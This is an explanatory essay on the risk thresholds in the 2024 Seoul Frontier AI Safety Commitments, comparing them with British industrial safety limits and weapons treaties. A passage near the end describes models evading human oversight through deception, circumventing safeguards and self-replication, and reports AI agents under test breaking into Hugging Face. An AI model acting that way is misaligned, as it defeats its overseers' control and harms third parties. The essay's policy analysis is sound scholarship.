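# "Severe risks" and "intolerable" thresholds in the 2024 Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments

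## The Seoul summit and the commitments companies signed

Sixteen AI companies made the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. Each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most advanced models, and to decide in advance the point at which those risks would become intolerable. The commitments cover only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The full text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is about two pages long.

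The United Kingdom and the Republic of Korea co-hosted the summit on 21 and 22 May. It was the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Paris in February 2025. According to the UK government's press release announcing the companies' commitments, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak co-chaired a virtual session of world leaders on the first day, and the two countries' technology ministers chaired a session with their counterparts on the second. The ministers also issued a statement about severe risks, which is separate from the companies' commitments.

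Nine of the sixteen companies were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. MLex (2025) reported that on 7 February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the British government added the chip designer NVIDIA, the Californian start-up Magic, which works on automating research and programming, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI. This brought the total to twenty signatories, three of them Chinese. The Chinese company DeepSeek was not among them. The UK government's page for the Commitments lists no later additions.

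### The vocabulary of risk

The Commitments use a few terms from risk management, and much of the later disagreement is about them. Harm is the damage that results when something goes wrong, such as a broken leg and a wrecked car in a crash. Risk combines that damage with its likelihood, so driving on an icy road carries more risk than driving on a dry one, even if a crash would cause the same damage.

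A mitigation is a measure that lowers risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of research on general-purpose AI, gives the example of infectious disease, where vaccines, masks and hand-washing are each imperfect but together cut the risk of infection substantially. AI companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who may use them, and protect the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Residual risk is the risk that remains once mitigations are in place, such as the chance that a vaccinated person wearing a mask still catches flu. Some companies care most about marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do without it.

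A threshold is a limit that triggers some action. One of the two main kinds is a risk threshold, which gives a likelihood for a given amount of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites the American aviation rule that a failure which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. At that limit, a fleet that flies ten million hours a year would average one such failure per century. In British nuclear regulation, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. For AI, a risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage.

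A capability threshold is a limit on what a thing can do. For example, many countries require a special licence for motorcycles above a certain engine power, however careful the rider is. In AI, the standard example is a model that could help a novice make a known biological weapon. Developers have a particular reason to watch capabilities because they cannot fully predict what the next model will be able to do. In a text for the Bletchley summit, Anthropic compared this to each new model of car having some chance of gaining a new and dangerous power, such as a rocket boost.

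Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to the harm that society cares about, but estimates of risk from AI are still highly unreliable. Capabilities are easier to test, but they are an imperfect proxy for risk, which also depends on how many people want to misuse a model, whether they can get access to it and how well society has prepared. Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then using that decision to choose capability thresholds, and relying mainly on those capability thresholds in practice.

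Companies have mostly set capability thresholds without first setting limits on risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that capability thresholds were the most common approach in the frameworks it surveyed, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk found in aviation and nuclear power. A company can therefore describe in detail the capability that worries it without disclosing how much harm, and at what likelihood, it would treat as "severe" or "intolerable".

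### Eight paragraphs and no enforcement

The Commitments group eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes.

| Outcome | Paragraph | What each company promises |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Managing risk | I | Assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training |
| | II | Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and monitor how close a model comes to them |
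| | III | Explain how it will choose and apply mitigations to keep risks within the thresholds |
| | IV | Set out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold, and go ahead only if it judges that residual risk would stay below |
| | V | Keep investing in its ability to do all of this |
| 2. Accountability | VI | Keep to paragraphs I–V, and assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources |
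| 3. Transparency | VII | Be open about how it carries out the promises, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive details |
| | VIII | Explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its risks, its framework and its adherence to that framework |

Paragraphs II to IV form a sequence. Suppose a company sets a threshold at the point where a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and its tests suggest that a new model can do so. The company then adds mitigations, perhaps refusal training and tighter limits on access, and estimates the residual risk. If that risk falls below the threshold, work may continue. If no mitigation can bring it below the threshold, the company has promised in paragraph IV to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Keeping the model off the market would not be enough, because the promise also covers development. But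 the company chooses the threshold, runs or commissions the tests, and makes the final assessment of the residual risk.

The signatories promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit, showing how they had met these commitments. This gave the original sixteen a little under nine months. By December 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had a published framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. The companies also affirmed existing good practices, with no deadline, including red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), protecting unreleased weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and providing tools that let users recognise AI-generated sound and images.

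The text gives no one the power to enforce it and provides for no penalties, inspectors or complaints procedure. A company may change its approach as the science develops if it publishes the change and its reasons. Under paragraph VII, it may withhold information whose release would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit. It should still share more detail with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. The words "if at all" in paragraph VIII allow a company to report that no outsiders were involved.

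In the UK government's announcement, AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise in the Commitments to halt dangerous models, but added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany a voluntary commitment. Dan Hendrycks, safety adviser to xAI, called the promises a foundation for domestic law. Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected them to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough.

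The only pressure the text creates is the one Garfinkel expects, that outsiders can hold a company to the thresholds it publishes. How well this works depends on what outsiders can see, which so far is not much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found few external assessments of whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. It also cites research that found companies kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly.

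### The frameworks that came first

Three signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), already had the required kind of document when they signed, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), an earlier edition of the same survey.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) came first, taking effect on 19 September 2023. It set out a series of safety levels, which the company modelled loosely on the rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level pairs a set of capabilities with the safeguards they require, and Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, METR, then called ARC Evals, helped Anthropic write the policy and published a general outline for such policies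 a few days later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December, with new terms but a similar structure.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) describe a three-step procedure in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*: identify the minimum capabilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, test models often enough to get a warning before they reach that level, and apply a mitigation plan when the warning comes. They considered these risks beyond the reach of models at the time, and aimed to have the framework fully in place by early 2025, when the Seoul deadline also fell.

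Paragraphs I to IV of the Commitments cover, in more general terms, what these documents already contained. METR found that all three frameworks included capability thresholds, tests to see whether a model is approaching them, protection of weights and limits on deployment once it does, and conditions for stopping if the safeguards fall short. Before Seoul, the British government was already recommending this approach as "responsible capability scaling". Anthropic welcomed this in *Responsible Capability Scaling* and wanted every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. At the signing, OpenAI's Anna Makanju presented the Commitments as a way to spread practices like her company's own framework. Sixteen companies from several continents promised at Seoul to follow what had been the practice of three, all with headquarters or owners in the United States.

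Anthropic and OpenAI had aimed their frameworks at "catastrophic" risks since 2023, while Google DeepMind wrote of "severe" harm. The Commitments use "severe" but do not define it, so each signatory had to decide what counted as severe when it wrote its own framework. Statements in the UK government's announcement suggested that the signatories had different dangers in mind. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, spoke of "the most severe risks of advanced AI", whereas Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, gave misinformation, data security and bias as examples of the most pressing concerns. Both companies had agreed to the same threshold clause. The text leaves open whether "severe" was a neutral term that covered both men's concerns or a milder name for the catastrophes that Anthropic and OpenAI had been writing about.

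## What the threshold clause says and what it leaves open

Paragraph II of the Commitments, as the UK government published them, has five sentences. In the first, companies promise to "set out thresholds at which severe risks posed by a model or system" would, "unless adequately mitigated", be "deemed intolerable". In the second, they promise to assess whether a model has breached those thresholds and how close it is to doing so. The other three sentences cover how companies arrive at their thresholds, and use "should" instead of "will". Companies should take input from "trusted actors", align their thresholds with relevant international agreements, and provide an explanation and specific examples.

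### The wording of paragraph II

"Severe" describes the risks, and since risk combines harm with likelihood, "severe risks" has two possible meanings. It could mean a small chance of very great harm, or a high level of risk overall, which might come from moderate harm that is almost certain to happen. People often switch between these meanings. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), published by Britain's regulator of industrial safety, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives the example of someone who sees a racehorse heading for a high fence and says "that's risky". They may mean that a fall would be nasty, without thinking it likely.

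On either meaning, the Commitments contain no scale. A company could start counting at ten deaths or at ten thousand. It could include or exclude economic damage, and decide for itself whether fraud or disinformation can ever add up to a severe risk. Koessler and colleagues list further choices that anyone setting a limit on risk has to make, and Paragraph II leaves these open too. They include the period the limit covers and the ways of causing harm that count. A twelve-month period would suit a company's business cycle but miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop. A limit might cover harm to users and harm by malicious users but exclude job losses caused by AI.

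The phrase "posed by a model or system" leaves open whether to count the total risk or only the marginal risk, meaning the increase that a model causes. For dangers that exist anyway, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase. The baseline for measuring it could be a world without today's AI or one that already contains competitors' models. Koessler and colleagues also warn against including models that competitors are expected to release in the baseline, because each company might then behave recklessly on the grounds that the others will.

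The Commitments do not specify who decides which risks are "deemed intolerable", but because the company sets the threshold, the decision is the company's. It should take input from trusted actors, including, "as appropriate", its home government, defined as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Mistral AI would therefore consult the French government and Zhipu AI the Chinese one. People in other countries might use the same models and face the same dangers, but their governments have a say only if the company chooses to trust them. The company can also reject any advice it receives. By contrast, HSE wrote of nuclear power in 1988 that the people who have to bear a risk should make the final judgement on whether it is tolerable, with experts advising them.

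The clause does not name the international agreements it refers to. A company based in a country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention might reasonably conclude that its thresholds should cover help with such weapons, but the clause does not say so.

The most useful part of paragraph II for outsiders may be its request for examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. An example can show what a company fears without giving a number, but its usefulness depends on how close it is to the threshold. If a company's only example is a model that guides a terrorist group through an attack on a whole city, readers learn only what they could have guessed and still do not know where the company would set the threshold.

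A note at the end of the Commitments allows companies to base thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the context of deployment or "other relevant risk factors". It adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. That rules out a threshold such as "an unacceptable danger to society", which nobody could test. The note does not say who must be able to make the assessment, so a threshold that only the company's own staff can check, using unpublished tests, would still qualify.

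### Before or after safeguards

"Unless adequately mitigated" is the hardest phrase in the clause to interpret. The clause includes no test for whether mitigation is adequate, and the phrase leaves unclear whether a threshold applies to a model before or after the company adds safeguards.

Paragraph II on its own suggests that a threshold is a trigger for safeguards. The company identifies the point at which a model without safeguards would be too dangerous, and a model that reaches that point needs them. Paragraphs III to V suggest that a threshold is a limit on the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. Under paragraph IV, companies promise to set out processes for developing and deploying a model further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds".

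If the threshold is a level of risk, it can serve as both the trigger for safeguards and the ceiling on the risk that remains. The company measures the risk without safeguards, adds them and measures again. A capability threshold cannot serve as a ceiling in this way. Suppose the threshold is the ability to guide a novice to a known biological weapon. Restricting who may use the model, or guarding its weights against theft, makes an attack less likely but leaves the model just as capable, so it stays above the threshold. The company can only argue that these measures make the capability safe enough, which depends on what "adequately" means. Most companies chose capability thresholds, so most have a trigger but no stated ceiling for the residual risk.

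The promise to stop begins "in the extreme", which may mean "as a last resort" but could also limit the promise to extreme cases. It applies if mitigations "cannot be applied" to keep risks below the thresholds, so a company might argue that it need not stop if the right safeguards are possible but two years away. That argument is fairly weak, because the preceding sentence of the commitments allows work to continue only when residual risk would stay below the threshold. The company would therefore have to wait for the safeguards. But the company assesses that risk itself, and because it is free to revise its approach, it could raise the threshold to avoid stopping.

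### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that without a new AI model there is a 0.1% chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. The average, or expected, toll is the chance multiplied by the number of deaths, which is one death a year. The model would help attackers enough to raise the chance to 1%, or ten expected deaths a year, so it adds nine. Its developer trains it to refuse dangerous requests, restricts access to it, and estimates that these safeguards remove 90% of the added risk. By that estimate, the model now adds 0.9 expected deaths a year.

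Suppose three companies have each built this model and set a different limit on the expected deaths a model may add per year.

| Limit | Without safeguards (9 added deaths) | With safeguards (0.9 added deaths) | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Below the limit | Below the limit | Release the model without safeguards |
| 5 | Above the limit | Below the limit | Release the model with safeguards |
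| 0.5 | Above the limit | Above the limit | Find stronger safeguards, or neither develop nor release the model |

The company with the limit of 0.5 would need safeguards that remove more than 94% of the added risk. If it could not find them, paragraph IV would oblige it to give up the model. The company with the limit of 20 could release the same model immediately without safeguards. Yet all three limits satisfy paragraph II. Each marks the point at which the company would consider the risk intolerable, and anyone with the estimates could check whether a model reaches it. Each company could also consult its government, explain its reasoning and supply examples.

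With a limit of 5, it also matters whether the threshold is a trigger or a ceiling. Suppose the company adds weak safeguards that remove only 30% of the added risk, leaving 6.3 expected deaths a year. The company must do more if the threshold is a ceiling, but if it is only a trigger, the company has responded to the breach and may claim that its response was adequate.

The choice of baseline can also reverse the result. Without the model, the risk of such an attack is one expected death a year. The model with safeguards adds 0.9, which brings the total to 1.9. Under a limit of 1.5, the model passes if the company counts marginal risk and fails if it counts total risk.

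Even the strictest of the three companies looks lenient beside some industrial regulators. Its limit of 0.5 expected deaths would allow the model to add a 1 in 2,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 1,000 people. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of official limits for accidents on that scale. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a chance above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable, while the Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels is 1 in a billion. The comparison is rough, since a model available worldwide is unlike a tunnel. But the British and Swiss limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so even regulators who put a number on "intolerable" risk can mean very different things by the word.

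A company that uses expected deaths chooses to treat one accident that kills 1,000 people as equal to 1,000 accidents that kill one person each. Dutch nuclear regulators weigh large accidents more heavily. The formula that Koessler and colleagues quote allows a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people but only 1 in a billion for one that kills 1,000, so the permitted chance falls ten-thousandfold when deaths increase a hundredfold. A company with such a rule would judge the invented model far more harshly than any of the three companies in the table would.

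### Two traditions behind "intolerable"

Regulators in Britain have talked about tolerable risk since the 1980s. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, in his report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE did so in 1988, revised the document in 1992, and remarked that this use of "tolerable" had been new. It distinguished tolerating a risk from accepting it, which means being prepared to take the risk more or less as it is. People who tolerate a risk put up with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it properly, and expect further reductions where possible.

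The fullest account is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which divides risks into three bands. The top band contains risks that HSE regards as unacceptable whatever the benefits, apart from exceptional cases. The middle band contains tolerable risks, which the people responsible must keep as low as reasonably practicable. The bottom band contains risks so small that HSE would not usually ask for further action. The top band begins at a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year for workers and, as in nuclear regulation, at 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, who have the risk imposed on them. The bottom band lies below 1 in a million for both groups.

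HSE has a separate limit for large accidents at a single industrial site. It regards the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people as "intolerable" if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. This figure comes from the case of Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames, rather than from a general theory of how many deaths are too many. Ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk to people living near the installations was just tolerable. HSE calls its limits guidelines, to be interpreted with common sense, and notes that the limits for individuals "rarely bite" because most industries do much better.

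HSE usually calls the top band "unacceptable", but its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a now-withdrawn document for inspectors of major accident hazard sites, labels it "Intolerable Risk". Operators in this band must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost. In the middle band, they must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 and mentions a suggestion that costs could reach ten times the benefit before becoming disproportionate. On those figures, an operator close to the intolerable limit might have to spend up to £16.5 million to prevent one expected death.

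The Commitments provide no such test for "adequately mitigated". British operators have a number that marks the top band and a rule for deciding when they have done enough below it, while signatories to the Commitments have neither. Once a company estimates that the risk is below its threshold, paragraphs II to IV do not require it to reduce the risk further, even if doing so would cost almost nothing.

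The other tradition is prohibition. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) links thresholds for intolerable AI risk to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Those treaties rest on the idea that some risks are intolerable by nature and call for a ban, however carefully they are managed. The paper treats the Commitments and the ministers' statement from Seoul as the start of similar efforts in AI.

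The wording of paragraph II fits industrial safety better than arms control. It lets a company keep a dangerous model if the company mitigates the risk, whereas a government cannot keep biological weapons by promising to store them carefully. Monitoring, mitigation and residual risk are also standard terms in factory and power station safety. Paragraph IV reads more like a treaty ban because it includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model at all.

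But industrial safety regulation also includes outright bans. Under the heading "Intolerable risks", HSE gives the example of 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that turns readily from a solid into a vapour. Britain banned its manufacture and use in 1967 because workers' exposure was so difficult to control. It also banned certain lead glazes in pottery. In both cases, regulators had no control they could trust. Under paragraph IV, a company must likewise stop if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold. HSE also recognises public rejection as a possible reason to refuse a risk, even when experts consider the controls adequate. Paragraph IV has no equivalent, and only the company's own assessment can trigger its promise to stop.

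The Commitments do not explain where the word "intolerable" came from. Koessler and colleagues discuss the clause alongside nuclear power and aviation, and Jackson and colleagues discuss it alongside arms control, but neither group offers evidence from the drafting. The industrial origin is plausible because the British government co-hosted the summit and the language of tolerability is especially well established in British regulation, but this does not prove what the drafters had in mind.

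### Setting a limit on something hard to estimate

If the clause does belong to the tradition of industrial safety, its thresholds would naturally be limits on risk like those in the invented example. Soon after the summit, Koessler and colleagues considered whether companies should set such limits.

They argue that such a limit, besides referring directly to harm, lets a company hold different dangers to the same standard. If the limit is a number of expected deaths, a company can apply it to both cyberattacks and biological weapons. With separate capability thresholds, it might unknowingly allow far more risk in one area than in the other. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to see the estimate for a finished model and then decide that the risk is acceptable. Because the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can still invent better or cheaper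 ones.

They also criticise how companies were choosing capability thresholds in 2024. Companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was. This can make thresholds stricter than they need to be.

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons why risk estimates are unreliable. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the worst outcomes are rare or have never happened. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have intelligence about who might want to carry out an attack. A numerical limit also gives a company that wants to release a model a reason to produce a low estimate. To counter this incentive, they suggest dividing the estimate among separate assessors. For a biological attack, each assessor could estimate how much the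 model helps with one stage, from the initial idea to the release of the weapon, so that no single person determines the final figure.

Setting a limit also means deciding how much a human life is worth, how much future generations count and how cautious to be when the facts are uncertain. Some people would prefer not to put such judgements into numbers. Koessler and colleagues reply that companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model.

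In the invented example, a company that followed the advice to set a risk limit first might set it at five added deaths a year. It would then map the steps by which the model's help could lead to an attack, and estimate how much biological skill a model would need before it added more than five deaths a year. That level becomes the capability threshold, which the company can test for. The estimate should inform the choice of threshold but not dictate it, because the company may have good reason to distrust the figures.

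A modest error can change the outcome. In the invented example, the model raises the yearly chance of an attack to 1%. If the true figure were 0.5%, the model would add four expected deaths instead of nine. That is below the limit of five, so it would need no safeguards. Few people would claim to know the chance of a biological attack to within a factor of two.

Jackson and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, found that there was still no consensus in 2026 on the best way to model risks from advanced AI. They also observed that the Commitments, like the laws that came later, largely leave the methods undefined. The usual way to check a risk model is to compare its predictions with what happened, as insurers do with floods. This isn't possible for AI catastrophes, because there are no past cases to compare with and the models are meant to help prevent them.

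Some of their findings pose particular problems for paragraph II. Most models of risk cover only a few scenarios, so they tend to give a minimum estimate, whereas a company that wants to show it is below a threshold needs something closer to a maximum. Two models may also give very different estimates of the total damage but rank the same safeguard as most helpful. That shared result helps a company decide where to spend money on safety, but not whether it has crossed a threshold, which depends on the total.

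Capability thresholds avoid some of this difficulty but have problems of their own. Jackson and colleagues give the example of "meaningful uplift" in making biological weapons, where uplift is the extra help a model gives an attacker. The concern is real, but two companies could test the same model and disagree about whether the help was meaningful. The recommendation to work back from a risk limit to a capability threshold still seems sound, provided the company publishes the limit.

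### Reasons for the loose wording

Tech Monitor (2024) reported as the summit opened that the companies had not agreed on a common, precise definition of the thresholds, but that full definitions were expected before the Paris summit. Tino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, welcomed the planned frameworks, which he thought would help countries balance innovation with safety. Bengio called for regulation alongside the voluntary commitments, which suggests he had less confidence in what companies would write by themselves.

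The signatories had good reasons not to agree on a number in May 2024. The Commitments refer to the "evolving state of the science", and a figure chosen then would have rested on estimates that experts still could not validate two years later. The companies also had their headquarters in six countries, whose governments differ on much more than AI. HSE observed in 2001 that a risk may be unacceptable in one society and tolerable in another, and that the answer may change between peace and war. Britain and Switzerland can differ by a factor of 100,000 in the risk they tolerate from accidents with dangerous substances, so companies from California to Beijing were very unlikely to agree on a common limit for AI. If the Commitments had required one, far fewer companies might have signed.

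But a promise that a company can keep with almost any threshold does little to restrain it. The companies that profit from a model choose the threshold, while much of the harm would fall on people who have no say in the decision. This is why Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to set limits on risk. They accept that agreeing on a limit will be hard, but see that as a reason to start early.

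The defence is more convincing about the lack of a common number than about the other gaps, which the companies could have closed without better science or a treaty. Each could have promised to state which harms it counts and over what period, whether its threshold applies before or after safeguards, what baseline it uses, and who makes the final decision. Regulators in other industries had been answering such questions for decades. With those answers and even a rough figure from each company, readers could have distinguished a limit of 20 deaths from a limit of 0.5.

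## What governments meant by severe risks

The day after the companies announced their Commitments, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed on a separate text, the Seoul Ministerial Statement. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces it in full. The statement covers safety, innovation and the sharing of AI's benefits, but does not mention the Commitments. China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Zhipu AI was to consult its home government on its thresholds, where appropriate, but that government had not joined the effort to decide when risks become severe.

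### Weapons and loss of oversight

Like the companies, the ministers did not define "severe" or give a number of deaths or an amount of damage, but they gave two examples of what a model might do to pose severe risks.

The example in paragraph 1.3 is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. A non-state actor is a person or group outside any government, such as a terrorist cell. The example covers every stage of an attack, so a model could count if it only helped a group buy ingredients or only helped it spray a finished agent. "Meaningfully" presumably excludes help no better than a school chemistry textbook, but the ministers did not say how to measure whether help is meaningful. Jackson and colleagues found the same problem with "meaningful uplift".

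The ministers also cited the conventions on chemical and biological weapons and United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors. Paragraph II of the Commitments names no specific treaties.

The example in paragraph 1.4 is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A capability is something a model can do and a propensity is something it tends to do, so a model that could copy itself to another computer but never tries has only the capability. The ministers listed several ways of evading oversight: getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, and replicating or adapting without human permission. They added that governments needed more empirical data on highly autonomous systems.

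Evading oversight can lead to harm but may hurt nobody by itself. A model that copied itself to a rented server and then did nothing would have escaped control without injuring anyone. The ministers could still reasonably call the risk severe, since risk includes harm that has not happened yet, but their example does not show how much harm they feared.

That gap matters more now that AI systems have evaded safeguards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel saw the incident as evidence that existing safeguards were unravelling. The agents' behaviour closely resembles the ministers' example, but there is still no agreed threshold for deciding whether the risk was severe.

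Neither example involves cyberattacks, nuclear weapons or disinformation, but the ministers didn't exclude these. They wrote only that severe risks "could be posed" in the two ways they described. They evidently saw severe risks as a subset of AI risks, since they began the safety section with "the full spectrum of AI risks" before turning to severe ones.

### Why severe and intolerable are different lines

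The ministers wanted to identify the point at which risks from frontier AI "would be severe without appropriate mitigations". The companies promised to identify the point at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. A severe risk can still be tolerable, so the companies had to decide which serious risks to accept, whereas the ministers were asking only how serious a risk is.

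Suppose governments decided that a model poses a severe risk if, without safeguards, it would add at least one expected death a year, and a company considered the risk intolerable at five. A model that would add three would pose a severe risk but not an intolerable one. The company could release the model as it is under its own threshold, but governments would have reason to have outsiders test it, because they undertook in paragraph 1.2 to promote credible external evaluations of models that could pose severe risks.

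Without safeguards, the model in the previous section's invented example would add nine deaths a year, which puts it over both lines. With safeguards it would add only 0.9, so the company can go ahead. But the model is still over the governments' line, because that line applies to the model without safeguards.

Reading the ministers' line as a limit on what is tolerable turns it into something close to a ban, because no safeguard, however effective, could bring a model back under it. Governments that expected this reading would probably set the line very high, which would make it of little use as an early warning. The opposite mistake favors companies. If a company announces that its model is below its threshold, readers may conclude that the model poses no severe risk, when the company has claimed only that it is prepared to tolerate the risk.

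Journalists immediately confused the two thresholds. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that 27 nations and the EU would "set red lines", and described the thresholds as points at which risks would be "unacceptable" without safeguards. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, was more careful, explaining that companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release their models, while countries would work out "where risks become severe". Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, told the same publication that international agreement on red lines was vital, meaning the point at which AI development becomes unacceptably dangerous. The ministers had not committed to identifying that point.

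The companies' frameworks also blur the distinction. METR describes the capability thresholds in them as points at which a capability "would pose severe risk and require new mitigations". This is close to the ministers' threshold and gives little indication of what a company would find intolerable.

### What became of the promised thresholds

In paragraph W3, the ministers set out a plan to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds for severe risk and define the capabilities that could pose it, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit in February 2025. This was a cautious promise, since governments could consider a proposal and then reject it. The British announcement was bolder and described countries as agreeing for the first time to develop "shared risk thresholds".

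The AI safety institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, came closest to making a proposal. Nine countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. One of its founding papers, the *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), recommends that assessors compare a model's risk with criteria "such as tolerance levels or thresholds". It suggests defining the tolerable level in advance and illustrating it with example scenarios, much as companies are asked to do in paragraph II. But it sets no level, and leaves each member free to make its own trade-offs between risk and benefit. The European Commission expected the network to discuss how to take this work further before the Paris summit.

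The official Paris statement should have followed up the promise made at Seoul, but it contains neither thresholds nor proposals for them. In the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), the signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". Their paragraph on trust and safety singles out only one danger, to the integrity of information. The word "severe" does not appear in the statement. Fifty-eight countries signed, along with the EU and the African Union Commission, and 21 of them had signed the Ministerial Statement nine months earlier. China signed this time. Business Standard (2025) reported that the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The United Kingdom had co-hosted the Seoul summit.

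A year later, far more countries endorsed the New Delhi summit's declaration, which contained even less about danger. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Neither "risk" nor "threshold" appears in the declaration. Its paragraph on security recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" and of policies that enable innovation. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that the declaration contained no concrete commitments.

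The network of institutes has continued to meet, but on a narrower subject. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the network's "evolving priorities". Two months later, the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* set out eight points on which members agreed, such as reporting methods openly and testing in several languages, but none concerned thresholds. The institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes how the network then completed its first guide to good practice at a meeting in Seoul. The guide advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks, making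 results comparable and drawing out a model's full abilities.

This work does carry out the plan in paragraph 1.6 of the Ministerial Statement to share good practice and develop testing guidelines. It would also make thresholds easier to apply if governments agreed on any, which they have not yet done.

### New calls for common limits

Campaigners took up the idea in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. In the Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), they asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on verifiable "do-not-cross" limits with robust enforcement. They want these limits to build on companies' voluntary commitments and hold every advanced developer to "shared thresholds".

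These demands go well beyond the Ministerial Statement, in which ministers planned only to identify severe risks. Setting a limit that nobody may cross requires deciding which risks are intolerable. The campaign also lists more dangers. Fast Company's *Global leaders call for urgent AI regulations establishing red lines* (2025) mentions mass disinformation and systematic human rights abuses alongside engineered pandemics and the loss of human oversight. A longer list may attract more supporters, but it also gives governments more to disagree about, and they have not reached an agreement so far.

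Some governments have since asked for thresholds again. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published a call for mandatory testing and for a possible UN institution that would convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. According to the Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 leaders endorsed the call, which does not specify the thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign.

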